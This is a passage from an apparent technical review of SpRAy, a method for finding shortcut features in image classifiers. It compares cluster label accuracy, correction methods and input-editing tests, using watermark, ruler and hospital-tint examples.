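Delzer and Bender report a "label accuracy" for each group that SpRAy found. This is the group's precision, the share of its members with the correct confounder label. The table below adds recall and kappa, calculated from the published sizes and percentages. Each pair of numbers gives the value for confounder label 0, then label 1.

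| Dataset version | Class | True sizes | Found sizes | Precision, % | Recall, % | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark | 490 / 10 | 490 / 10 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 1.00 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright | 10 / 490 | 11 / 489 | 81.8 / 99.8 | 90.0 / 99.6 | 0.85 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Dark | 250 / 250 | 248 / 252 | 99.2 / 98.4 | 98.4 / 99.2 | 0.98 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright | 490 / 10 | 491 / 9 | 99.8 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 90.0 | 0.95 |
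| Smiling, symmetric | Unsmiling | 490 / 10 | 470 / 30 | 99.1 / 20.0 | 95.1 / 60.0 | 0.28 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling | 10 / 490 | 12 / 488 | 58.3 / 99.4 | 70.0 / 99.0 | 0.63 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Both | 250 / 250, 490 / 10 | No usable labels | | | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy | 490 / 10 | No usable labels | | | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancerous | 10 / 490 | 11 / 489 | 72.7 / 99.6 | 80.0 / 99.4 | 0.76 |
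| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Healthy | 250 / 250 | 195 / 299 | 71.3 / 64.5 | 55.6 / 77.2 | 0.34 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancerous | 490 / 10 | 489 / 11 | 99.8 / 81.8 | 99.6 / 90.0 | 0.85 |
| Follicles | Primordial | 401 / 125 | 434 / 92 | 87.3 / 76.1 | 94.5 / 56.0 | 0.56 |
| Follicles | Growing | 114 / 660 | 145 / 629 | 63.4 / 96.5 | 80.7 / 92.0 | 0.65 |
| Blond, symmetric | Both | 490 / 10, 10 / 490 | No usable labels | | | |
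| Blond, asymmetric | Both | 250 / 250, 490 / 10 | No usable labels | | | |

Two rows have errors or gaps in the original figures. The healthy tissue images in asymmetric Camelyon17 add up to 494 after clustering, six fewer than before. The Follicles row has 660 large growing follicles, but the study's description of the dataset gives a total of 459, so the Follicles results are less reliable than the others.

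Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy is reliable only when the confounder is simple and easy to separate in the maps. The best and worst results in the table support this, since SpRAy produced nearly perfect labels for background brightness and none for gender. The results in between are less consistent. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the confounder was the same hospital tint in both classes, yet kappa was 0.34 for healthy tissue, where the two groups were equal in size, and 0.85 for cancerous tissue, where one group had only ten images. Neither the complexity of the confounder nor the rarity of a group can explain that difference.

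The watermark result surprised the researchers because Lapuschkin and colleagues had found a source tag with the same method. The researchers point out that their own watermark was in every picture and varied continuously from transparent to opaque. A watermark just below 50 percent opacity counts as faint and one just above counts as bold, so putting two almost identical images in the same cluster can count as an error. This may have contributed to the result, but background brightness in Squares was also continuous and split at the midpoint. The watermark's small size and the greater variety of faces probably contributed too. For any continuous confounder, the analyst can repeat the count without the images near the threshold to see how many of the errors are borderline cases.

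Gender was the hardest confounder to recover for at least two further reasons. The hair-colour networks relied on it less than the smile networks relied on the watermark, so the maps differed less. Some of the dataset's labels are also inconsistent or wrong, and even a perfect clustering would not match those.

A cluster can be meaningful even if it agrees poorly with the confounder labels. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) argues that class labels are not a sound ground truth for clustering, and the objection also applies to confounder labels. They record one property that someone chose to annotate, but the maps may group more naturally by another. The blond-hair images, for example, grouped by background colour. The table measures how well SpRAy recovered the designated confounders, so it undercounts any other shortcuts the clusters revealed.

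### What poor labels cost in correction

Delzer and Bender used the labels in four correction methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO give small groups more weight in training, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC suppress a direction in the network's activations that represents the confounder. A fifth method, CFKD, trains on generated counterexamples and needs no group labels. For each of the other four, the researchers made one correction with the true labels and one with SpRAy's. These are the average group accuracies on test data, in percent, with the true-label result first:

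| Dataset version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
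| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Results were worse with SpRAy's labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons, better in five and the same in one. The average loss was about 2.8 points. The largest loss was for RR-ClArC on the smiling faces, where accuracy fell from 68.7 to 57.0 percent. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels did worse than no correction.

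Average accuracy can rise while accuracy in the worst group falls. On asymmetric Camelyon17, all four methods slightly raised average accuracy when they used SpRAy's labels, but three of them lowered worst-group accuracy from the uncorrected network's 42.1 percent to between 32 and 39 percent. With true labels, the same three methods raised it to between 55 and 76 percent.

Wrong labels do not explain every loss. The Squares labels were almost perfect, yet replacing the true labels with them lowered P-ClArC's score by 9.0 points in one version and raised RR-ClArC's by 7.2 in the other. Differences of that size must come largely from something else, and the researchers attribute them to how they chose among settings for each method.

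They kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. Except in Follicles, the smallest groups each had only two validation images. A mistake on one of them lowers that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average of the four groups by 12.5, while a mistake in a group of 98 lowers the average by about a quarter of a point. The version they kept may therefore have been chosen because it happened to classify two particular images correctly.

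Wrong labels make this problem worse. Of the unsmiling faces that SpRAy placed in the bold-watermark group, 80 percent had a faint watermark. A classifier that still relied on the watermark would get most of those right and would appear to have improved. For RR-ClArC on the smiling faces, the noisy labels kept the researchers from recognising a good correction. One of the 20 highest-ranked versions did about as well on the test data as the best version with true labels, but others ranked above it on the validation score.

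The same caution applies to the five improvements. For Follicles, P-ClArC scored 78.3 with SpRAy's labels and 76.6 with the true ones, but a different way of estimating the confounder's direction would have given 81.1 with the true labels. There is no sign that SpRAy's labels were better than the true ones. Repeating each correction with several random splits would show how much of each difference is noise. Until someone does that, the average loss is more informative than any single entry.

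CFKD, whose results do not depend on SpRAy, had the highest average in three of the five rows and nearly the highest in a fourth. It also had the advantage of using a network trained on balanced data to judge the generated images, which a human expert would normally do.

### Tuning with the answer in hand

Delzer and Bender doubt that anyone could reproduce their clusters without knowing the confounder, because the clusters required so much tuning. Twelve layers, three kinds of preprocessing and four embedding sizes would give 144 combinations, before counting any plot settings. Without labels, an analyst has no obvious reason to prefer the combination that shows the watermark to one that shows hairstyles.

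Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates the measured agreement. A random cluster of 30 faces would contain at least three of the ten bold watermarks less than 2 percent of the time, but the best of 20 independent random clusters would do so about 30 percent of the time. Such luck can make a modest match look better than it is, though it cannot plausibly explain the six watermarks the researchers found.

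Using labels this way is common in clustering research. *Git* (2021), which introduces a clustering algorithm, reports the best results from a label-guided search for settings and argues that this is fair because every competing algorithm gets the same treatment. That is reasonable for comparing the best each algorithm can do, but it doesn't help an analyst predict how well SpRAy will work on an unlabelled confounder.

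*Clustering Memes in Social Media* (2013) acknowledges that using the same labels for tuning and evaluation risks overfitting. It divides the data into five parts, tunes on four and evaluates on the fifth, in rotation. This cross-validation works poorly for rare groups, since a class with ten minority images would have only two in each part. It also tests whether the settings work on new images with the same confounder, which is easier than finding a different one.

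The problem in *A Practical Approach to Novel Class Discovery in Tabular Data* (2023), finding new classes in partly labelled data, is closer to the real one. The new classes have no labels, so the method hides the labels of about half the known classes, tunes its settings to recover those classes, and then applies the same settings to the new ones.

An analyst could do the same with confounders. At the plant clinic, the known confounders might be rulers and plant labels, with a coloured border deliberately added as a third. The analyst would choose the layer and clustering settings that best recovered the rulers and the border, fix them, and only then check how well they recovered the plant labels. A colleague who has not seen the confounder labels should mark the clusters, since someone who knows where the plant labels are may draw the boundary around them. Reporting the typical result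 across all the settings, as well as the best one, would show how much the result depended on the choice of settings.

The approach assumes that settings that work for one confounder will work for another. This is doubtful for SpRAy, because background brightness and the hospital tint separated best at different layers, so settings tuned on only one of them could have missed the other. The known confounders should therefore differ from one another as much as possible, and the analyst may need to keep several layers instead of only the best one.

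## Testing whether the classifier uses the feature

To prove that a confounder is a shortcut, the analyst has to show that the classifier's output depends on the confounder, and that it does so because the confounder is linked to the class. A cluster that matches the confounder perfectly is not enough, and a high attribution score is weak evidence for either claim. A model can give a large weight to an input unrelated to the class, and attribution methods may highlight a feature simply because it stands out in the image.

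### High relevance without a link to the class

A suppressor variable is an input that carries no information about the class but helps the model remove noise from another input. Suppose the plant clinic takes two sensor readings of each leaf. The first responds to both disease and glare from the lamp, and the second responds only to glare:

$$x_1 = y + g, \qquad x_2 = g$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a diseased leaf and −1 for a healthy one, and the glare $g$ varies at random. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first:

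$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

A positive score means "diseased", and the classifier is always right. When the glare is 3, a diseased leaf gives readings of 4 and 3, which produce a score of 1. LRP assigns these readings relevances of 4 and −3. An analyst who saw the −3 might conclude that the model uses glare as evidence of health, but glare is equally common with healthy and diseased leaves.

The model needs the second reading only to cancel the glare in the first. Setting it to zero would change the scores to 4 for a diseased leaf and 2 for a healthy one, so the model would call both diseased. That result could be mistaken for evidence that glare is a shortcut. Turning up the lamp is a better test because it raises both readings by the same amount. The score stays the same, whereas it would move towards one class if glare were a shortcut. An edit should therefore change a feature the way it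 changes in the world, including its effects on other inputs.

A translucent watermark that overlaps an animal could also be a suppressor. The network might use the watermark's pattern to recover the animal underneath, and stopping it from doing so could lower accuracy for no benefit.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined whether attribution maps can tell such cases apart. They made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a watermark near the top of the image. In the balanced version, half of each class had one, and the third version had none. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starts.

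The team then applied five attribution methods to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area $W$ in an image of $D$ pixels:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W} |R_p|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{p} |R_p|}$$

RIW was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever version of the data the network had trained on. The watermark covered 12 percent of the image, so a value of 2 means it received about 24 percent of the attribution. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most attribution. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in RIW, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced pictures explained only 2 or 3 percent.

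The researchers conclude that attribution mainly follows visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges. They repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that dark pixels had high numbers. The watermarked area then received less attribution than the same area without a watermark under LRP's ε-rule, but still received more under the αβ-rule.

This is a serious objection to treating a bright patch on a heatmap as proof of a shortcut. It also affects SpRAy, because a conspicuous watermark could produce a cluster even if the network had learned to ignore it. The objection is limited, though, because Clark and colleagues used small networks of one standard type, did not cluster the maps, and discarded the sign of the scores, so evidence for and against a class counted the same. Conspicuous features also don't always receive high relevance scores. When Lapuschkin and colleagues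 removed the source tag from a horse picture, their neural network's map hardly changed, although they used the αβ-rule with the same settings.

The most practical response is to treat the map as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing the input. Clark and colleagues could easily distinguish their three kinds of network by measuring performance on photographs with different arrangements of watermarks.

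### Four basic tests

The three-input leaf network, which calls a leaf diseased if its score is above 5, can illustrate the main tests:

| Test | What it shows | Result in the leaf network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from images that have it | Whether those predictions need it | Without the ruler, a diseased leaf's score falls from 10 to 3 |
| Insert the feature into images of other classes | Whether it is enough to produce the class | With a ruler, a healthy green leaf's score rises from 0 to 6 |
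| Vary the feature's strength | How much of it the prediction needs | The scores rise steadily with the ruler's strength |
| Make an equal-sized edit elsewhere | Whether editing alone disturbs the prediction | Covering an equal area of empty table leaves the score at 10 |

Removing a feature and inserting it can give different results. If the diseased leaf's spots were twice as strong, its score without the ruler would be 7, and the network would still call it diseased. Yet adding the ruler to a healthy leaf would change that leaf's label to diseased. The analyst should record scores as well as class labels, because the score can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

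Varying the strength helps to show where the threshold lies. A ruler that is partly out of the frame or faint might have a strength between 0 and 1:

| Strength of the ruler | Score of the diseased leaf | Score of the healthy leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 8.25 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |

At half strength, the ruler determines the classifier's answer for the diseased leaf but not for the healthy one. A steady rise like this is also harder to dismiss as the result of one badly edited picture.

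For a printed mark such as a watermark, the analyst can blend the mark into a picture $x$ with

$$h(x) = (1 - \alpha) \circ x + \alpha \circ z$$

where $z$ holds the mark's pixel values, $\alpha$ is its opacity at each pixel, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Raising $\alpha$ makes the mark stronger. Anders and colleagues blended watermarks into ImageNet photographs this way. They point out that adding a mark is usually easier than removing one, because an opaque mark destroys whatever was underneath. Pahde and colleagues suggest a way to save some of the manual work, which is to turn a heatmap of the artefact into a mask, cut the artefact out and paste it onto clean images.

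To summarise the effect over a set $X^-$ of images without the artefact, Anders and colleagues use the average size of the change:

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|} \sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

For the two leaves, inserting a full-strength ruler raises the scores by 7 and 6, so $S$ is 6.5. $S$ would also be 6.5 if one score had risen by 7 and the other had fallen by 6. The analyst should therefore also report the average signed change, since a shortcut should mostly push predictions towards its own class.

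If the analyst removes a ruler by painting over it with blurred background, the control edit should apply the same blur to an area of the same size and shape, at a similar distance from the leaf. Another useful control is to put a different object in the ruler's place. If a white plant label raises the score just as much, the network probably responds to pale, straight-edged objects in general. The analyst should choose all these edits in advance and try them on pictures that were not used to describe the cluster.

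### The horse tag, removed and inserted

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both of their models by removing the source tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The strong relevance in the corner of its map disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's prediction barely changed.

The paper does not report an equal-sized edit elsewhere in the picture, but the neural network partly serves as a control. Its stable prediction suggests that the retouching did not damage the horse or make the picture unrecognisable. The Fisher vector model could still be more sensitive to retouching in general, and an edit in another corner would have tested this.

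For the insertion test, the team placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly detected no horse in this picture, but it detected one after the team added the tag. The meadow alone was therefore not enough to cause the mistake, though it might have contributed, since horses often stand on grass. A car on a city street would have been a stricter test. The team reports the insertion only for the Fisher vector model, so the test doesn't show how the neural network would have responded.

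The results of these edits are persuasive because they are consistent, but they come from only a few pictures. Unedited horse pictures give broader support. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present, while the neural network found about the same share with or without it.

### Six borders for an aeroplane

The aeroplane case needed a more elaborate test because the hypothesis was less specific. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found a small cluster of maps from the neural network with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network might have been responding to smooth borders, blue borders or something else about the padding.

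To make pictures square, the software scaled the longest side to 256 pixels, filled the remaining space by repeating the outermost pixels, and then kept only the central 227 by 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph would have 32 rows of padding at the top and 32 at the bottom, and about 17 of each would remain after cropping.

The team compared this procedure with five alternatives and measured the average change in the network's aeroplane score:

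| Method | What happens at the border | Aeroplane score on aeroplane pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Copied border | The outermost pixels repeat | Baseline |
| Mirror | A reflection of the picture fills the space | Lower |
| Crop | The largest central square replaces the padded picture | Lower |
| Sky blue | One blue, sampled from a test picture, fills the space | A little lower |
| Random colour | One random colour fills the space | Lower, but less so than with noise |
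| Random noise | Every added pixel has a random value | Lowest |

The last three rows suggest that the network used both the colour and the smoothness of the border. A uniform border in a random colour lowered the score considerably more than a sky-blue one, which points to colour, but less than noise, which points to smoothness.

The comparison is incomplete because none of the six borders was both blue and textured, which would have shown whether blue still helps without smoothness. Noise also differs from a plain colour in more than one way, since it adds fine detail that would have been rare in the network's training photographs. Mirroring and cropping are even harder to interpret, because mirroring can copy clouds or buildings into the border and cropping enlarges the aeroplane relative to the frame.

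The maps changed along with the scores. Noise removed the relevance at the border and left the map almost unchanged within the original picture area. In the two example aeroplane pictures, sky-blue padding slightly raised the score, even though the blue did not match the real background. It also strengthened the relevance at the border, or created it where there had been none.

The team then repeated the comparison on all the test pictures without aeroplanes. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score further, while padding with a suitable constant colour raised it. The rise is stronger evidence than the drop on aeroplane pictures, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to raise the score of the one class the hypothesis was about.

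About 3,800 of these pictures were in landscape format and needed padding at the top and bottom, while about 900 were in portrait format and needed it at the sides. Constant padding raised the aeroplane score more in the landscape pictures, which fits the relevance maps. The team attributes this to people tilting the camera upwards to photograph an aeroplane in flight, which keeps roofs and other objects near the ground out of the picture.

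The border was probably not the main cue, though it contributed, because positive relevance in aeroplane pictures was concentrated on the aeroplanes, with relatively little in the background. This argument again relies on attribution, and average changes in score don't measure how many aeroplanes the network would miss with a different border. The more obvious practical risk is a false alarm, for instance when a camera points at an empty sky.

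### Changing an internal representation

Some features are hard to edit in an image. A hospital's colour tint, for example, covers the same pixels as the tissue. The analyst can instead change the activations at an internal layer, if a direction in that layer represents the feature.

A concept activation vector $v$ is an estimate of that direction, and the output's sensitivity to it is $\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$. In the leaf network, the two hidden neurons have activations (4, 2) for the diseased leaf with a ruler and (1, 1) for the same leaf without it. The ruler changes the activations by (3, 1), and scaling this change to length one gives $v = (3, 1)/\sqrt{10}$. The output is twice the first activation plus the second, so its gradient is (2, 1). The sensitivity is $(2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1)/\sqrt{10}$, or about 2.2. Because this is positive, moving the activations further in the ruler's direction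 raises the disease score.

With real images, the vector usually comes from a linear classifier, and suppressors can distort its estimate of the concept's direction. In the example with the two sensor readings, a classifier for disease has weights (1, −1), although disease changes only the first reading. The difference between the average readings of diseased and healthy leaves gives the correct direction, (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues recommend the Pattern-CAV, which is based on the same idea, for estimating a concept's direction. They still prefer the classifier's weights for predicting which images contain the concept.

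Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues developed to correct models, includes a way to remove a direction. Its augmentative version adds the artefact to examples of other classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer distinguishes the classes. The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no retraining and is therefore more useful as a test. It replaces the activations $a$ with

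$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

where $v$ has length one and $z$ is the average activation of images without the artefact. The first term removes everything along $v$, and the second puts back the amount that is typical of a clean image.

With (1, 1) as the clean reference, this works perfectly on the diseased leaf. The activations change from (4, 2) to (1, 1) and the score falls from 10 to 3, exactly as if the ruler had never been there. But the same operation also changes a healthy green leaf that has no ruler:

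| Leaf | Activations before | Score before | Activations after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with ruler | (4, 2) | 10 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Diseased, no ruler | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Healthy, no ruler | (0, 0) | 0 | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.8 |

The projection reduces the gap between the two leaves without a ruler from 3 points to 0.2. The spots change the activations by (1, 1), which is close to the ruler's direction, so removing that direction also removes most of the evidence from the spots. P-ClArC assumes that every other concept is at right angles to $v$, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

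Pahde and colleagues call this effect "collateral damage". Their example is a skin-lesion classifier in which lesion colours share a representation with natural variation in skin tone. A reactive version of P-ClArC limits the damage by projecting only selected images, such as those that appear to contain the artefact. This protects clean images, but projected images can still lose valid evidence.

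The estimated direction can also be wrong. If the clinic's staff mainly measure leaves with large spots, the leaves with and without rulers will differ in spot size even within the diseased class, and a vector trained on them will represent both rulers and large spots. Training it on pairs of the same photograph, with and without an inserted ruler, would remove this bias. It would not solve the overlap in the table above, because the ruler's direction was already exact there.

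If projecting out a direction changes the prediction, the network uses something along that direction, though it may not be the feature the direction is meant to represent. As a control, the analyst can project out random directions and directions for features that should be irrelevant. Editing the image itself is still worth trying, because if the two tests agree, a correlated feature is a less likely explanation.

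### Generated counterfactuals

In the tests so far, the analyst chooses what to change. A counterfactual explainer is a program that searches for a small change that would reverse the decision. For an image $x$, it looks for

$$x' = \arg\min_{u} d(x, u) \quad \text{such that the classifier gives } u \text{ a different class}$$

where $d$ measures how different two images are. Delzer and Bender explain that comparing $x'$ with the original can reveal which features the decision relied on.

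For the diseased leaf with a ruler and some green tissue, deleting the ruler lowers the score to 3 and reverses the decision. Deleting the spots lowers it only to 6, so the network still classifies the leaf as diseased. If the explainer could delete only one feature, it would have to delete the ruler to reverse the decision. An analyst who saw the ruler vanish while the spots stayed would have good reason to suspect a shortcut, even if they hadn't thought of rulers beforehand.

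One such image is not enough, partly because an explainer that is free to change any pixel can find a pattern that changes the network's output but that a person wouldn't notice. Anders and colleagues distinguish these adversarial examples, which rely on changes that work only on one image, from learned artefacts, which the model uses systematically. The analyst can tell them apart by making the same change to many other images. If removing rulers lowers the disease score throughout the class, the counterfactual has identified a feature the model uses generally.

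Many explainers use an image generator to keep the result realistic, but a generator trained on the clinic's photographs might remove the spots and the ruler together, because few of those photographs show a diseased leaf without a ruler. The analyst could not tell from that image which change reversed the decision, but could find out by making each change separately.

### When an edited image is unlike the training data

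A network may misclassify an edited image simply because it was trained on nothing similar. Clark and colleagues' experiment directly tests this objection, because one set of networks was trained without any watermarks. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat; chance is 50.

| Training photographs | Tested on confounded photographs | Tested on balanced photographs | Tested without watermarks |
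|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained without watermarks could not have learned the watermark as a shortcut, yet their performance fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on the balanced photographs and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The further drop suggests that the unfamiliar mark also pushed predictions towards "cat". A moderate drop after inserting a feature, even if the predictions shift in a consistent direction, therefore does not prove that the classifier learned a shortcut. The networks trained on confounded photographs lost much more, 13.3 points, when the watermarks became balanced.

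The wrong labels a classifier gives can help to distinguish a shortcut from general confusion. All ten of Anders and colleagues' digit networks became less accurate on coloured digits, but the one trained with coloured 2s was not especially prone to mistaking other digits for 2s, which suggests general confusion.

Removing a feature often produces a more familiar image than inserting one. About four fifths of the horse pictures had no source tag, so a horse picture with its tag cleanly removed resembles many training images, while a car picture with a horse archive's tag added resembles almost none. If both edits have the expected effect, unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation for the two results.

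Editing an internal layer has the same problem. In the leaf network, a healthy green leaf with a ruler has hidden activations of (3, 0), which the ruler projection changes to (1.5, −0.5). The second neuron can never output a negative number, so the final layer receives an input that no photograph could produce.

Avoiding digital editing is best where possible. The clinic could photograph 50 leaves twice from the same position, once with the ruler and once without. The pairs would have natural shadows and no retouching marks, so any systematic difference in the scores would come from the ruler or from small accidents such as a moved leaf.

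### Accuracy where the usual pairing is broken

Once someone has labelled the feature that SpRAy suggested, the analyst can also check accuracy in the minority groups, such as healthy leaves with a ruler. This test doesn't require editing the images, and it measures the errors that matter in practice.

A test set in which the feature is absent can make the problem look smaller than it is. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the confounded networks scored 86.3 on photographs without watermarks, but 79.0 when half of each class had one. The second score was lower because the watermarks often misled the networks, while removing them only took away a useful cue.

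The contrast was even larger in a second experiment, where the team trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The resulting networks scored 96.8 on similar test pictures, 87.0 on pictures with standardised lightness, and 64.3 when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes.

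Accuracy in a minority group is often uncertain because the group is small. If the clinic's classifier is right about 3 of the 10 healthy leaves with a ruler, its accuracy there is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 percent. If it were right about 30 of 100 such leaves, the interval would run from 21 to 40 percent. Photographing another 90 healthy leaves beside a ruler would be an easy way to get a much more precise estimate.

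The groups may also differ in more than the labelled feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that both of their models recognised horses more often in pictures with show-jumping hurdles. The Fisher vector model's relevance maps highlighted the hurdles, but the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles often showed a horse from the front in mid-jump, a pose that the neural network recognised particularly well. Group accuracy alone would have suggested that both models relied on the hurdles. Editing out the hurdle but leaving the jumping horse would test directly whether a model relies on it.

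## What it means when no suspicious cluster appears

An analyst may run SpRAy on every class and find nothing that looks like a shortcut. Either the classifier has none or the search missed it. How reassuring the empty result is depends on how often the search would find a shortcut if there were one. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the classifier uses a shortcut, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would reveal it. If a classifier without shortcuts never produces a suspicious cluster, the probability that a shortcut remains after an empty result is

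$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 30 percent. An empty result would lower the probability to about 7 percent if the detection rate were five in six, as in the coloured-digit control, but only to 28 percent if the rate were 10 percent. The rate varies a great deal between kinds of shortcut, so an empty result can be good evidence against a tag in a fixed corner but almost no evidence against a colour tint.

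### Shortcuts that do not split the class

Clustering relies on differences between maps, so it cannot isolate a feature that appears in every image of the class. Suppose the plant clinic's staff laid a ruler beside every diseased leaf. In the three-input leaf network, each diseased leaf with some green tissue would have relevances of 4 for the spots, 7 for the ruler and −1 for the green tissue. These maps would be identical, even though the ruler has the largest share of the relevance.

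The analyst might notice the ruler in the class's average map, which is worth inspecting even when there is only one cluster. A better test would be to add some diseased leaves without a ruler, perhaps from another clinic. Their relevances would be 4, 0 and −1, so their maps would be 7 away from the rest, and the network would misclassify them. The artificial outline in skull-stripped brain scans poses the same problem.

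A shortcut that varies continuously produces a gradual spread of maps with no gap in it. If the rulers ranged from invisible to fully visible, their relevance would range from 0 to 7, and most maps would have close neighbours on both sides. Six such maps, each linked only to the next, form a chain whose Laplacian has the eigenvalues

$$0,\ 0.27,\ 1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 3.73$$

No jump stands out, so the eigengap doesn't indicate a number of clusters. But the eigenvector for 0.27 is approximately (0.56, 0.41, 0.15, −0.15, −0.41, −0.56), which puts the photographs in order of ruler strength. An analyst who finds no eigengap can sort the images by each of the first few eigenvectors and compare the two ends of each list. This might have helped with the smiling faces, where the watermark's opacity varied continuously. Delzer and Bender add that the fainter watermarks could blend into the texture behind them,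 which would make the lower end of the list harder to interpret.

A colour cast or a texture can cover the whole image. The heatmap then has relevance on the leaf or the tissue, where the analyst expects it. Adebayo and colleagues tested something similar with their blurred backgrounds. They compared maps from models that relied on an artefact with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. Similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the hospital tag but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. (Another table in their appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with blurred hand X-rays, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

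Clustering relevance from an internal layer can help with such features. The analyst can also give all the images the same tint and see which scores change. Some shortcuts of this kind do show up in the clusters. Pahde and colleagues brightened some of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, and found that SpRAy easily revealed the change.

The tissue images from two hospitals are less encouraging, because a more conspicuous feature hid the tint. A few images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture, and in Delzer and Bender's sample the bar appeared only with healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the tint, so an analyst who stopped after finding the bar would have missed a shortcut that the network relied on heavily. Removing the images with the bar and repeating the analysis would make SpRAy more likely to reveal the tint.

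The heatmap also looks reassuring when the shortcut lies on top of the object. If the clinic's staff rinse diseased leaves before photographing them and the network responds to the shine, the relevance would fall on the leaf, often on the spots themselves. Pahde and colleagues warn that masking an overlapping artefact may also remove important information, so covering the shiny area would not show which feature mattered. Photographing the same leaves wet and dry would be a fairer test, since it changes the shine but not the spots.

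### How rare is too rare

A rare shortcut may have too few examples to form a cluster. With $k = \log n$ nearest neighbours per map in a class of $n$ images, a separate cluster needs at least $k + 1$ members. If a shortcut appears in 1 percent of a class, the numbers are as follows, with natural logarithms and $k$ rounded to the nearest whole number:

| Images in the class | Expected number with the shortcut | $\log n$ | $k$ | Smallest separate cluster |
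|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 5.3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 | 7 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 8.5 | 9 | 10 |

With 200 images, each of the two affected maps has only one other to link to, so at least four of its five nearest neighbours must be unaffected. The expected number of affected images reaches the minimum of eight at about 800 images. A class of 1,000 has enough on average, but if it is a random sample from a larger collection with a rate of 1 percent, it will contain fewer than eight about 22 percent of the time. With 5,000 images, having fewer than eight is extremely unlikely.

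A large enough group of images may still not form a cluster, because their maps must also resemble one another more than they resemble the other maps. If five of the ten rulers are in the left corner and five in the right, each set is too small to separate when $k$ is 7. Delzer and Bender suggest that in their more complex datasets, the few minority images may have varied too much to share a consistent pattern.

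The best remedy is to collect more images of the class. Copying the existing ones would not help, because any image could then form a cluster with its own copies. Lowering $k$ to 3 would reduce the minimum cluster size to four images, but it could break the majority into accidental pieces. The analyst can also look for isolated maps without clustering, for example by listing those furthest from their fifth-nearest neighbour. A pair of unusual maps might stand out on that list.

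### People who do not know what to look for

Even if the maps contain signs of a shortcut, someone has to recognise them. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether people do so without a particular shortcut in mind. The researchers chose at random which of the 200 participants to warn about artefacts. About half of the 200 had trained a machine learning model, and 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field.

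Participants saw the dog-breed classifier's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: attribution maps, concept scores, or a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction. Their median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not" recommending the classifier) to 5 ("definitely"), were:

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
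|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
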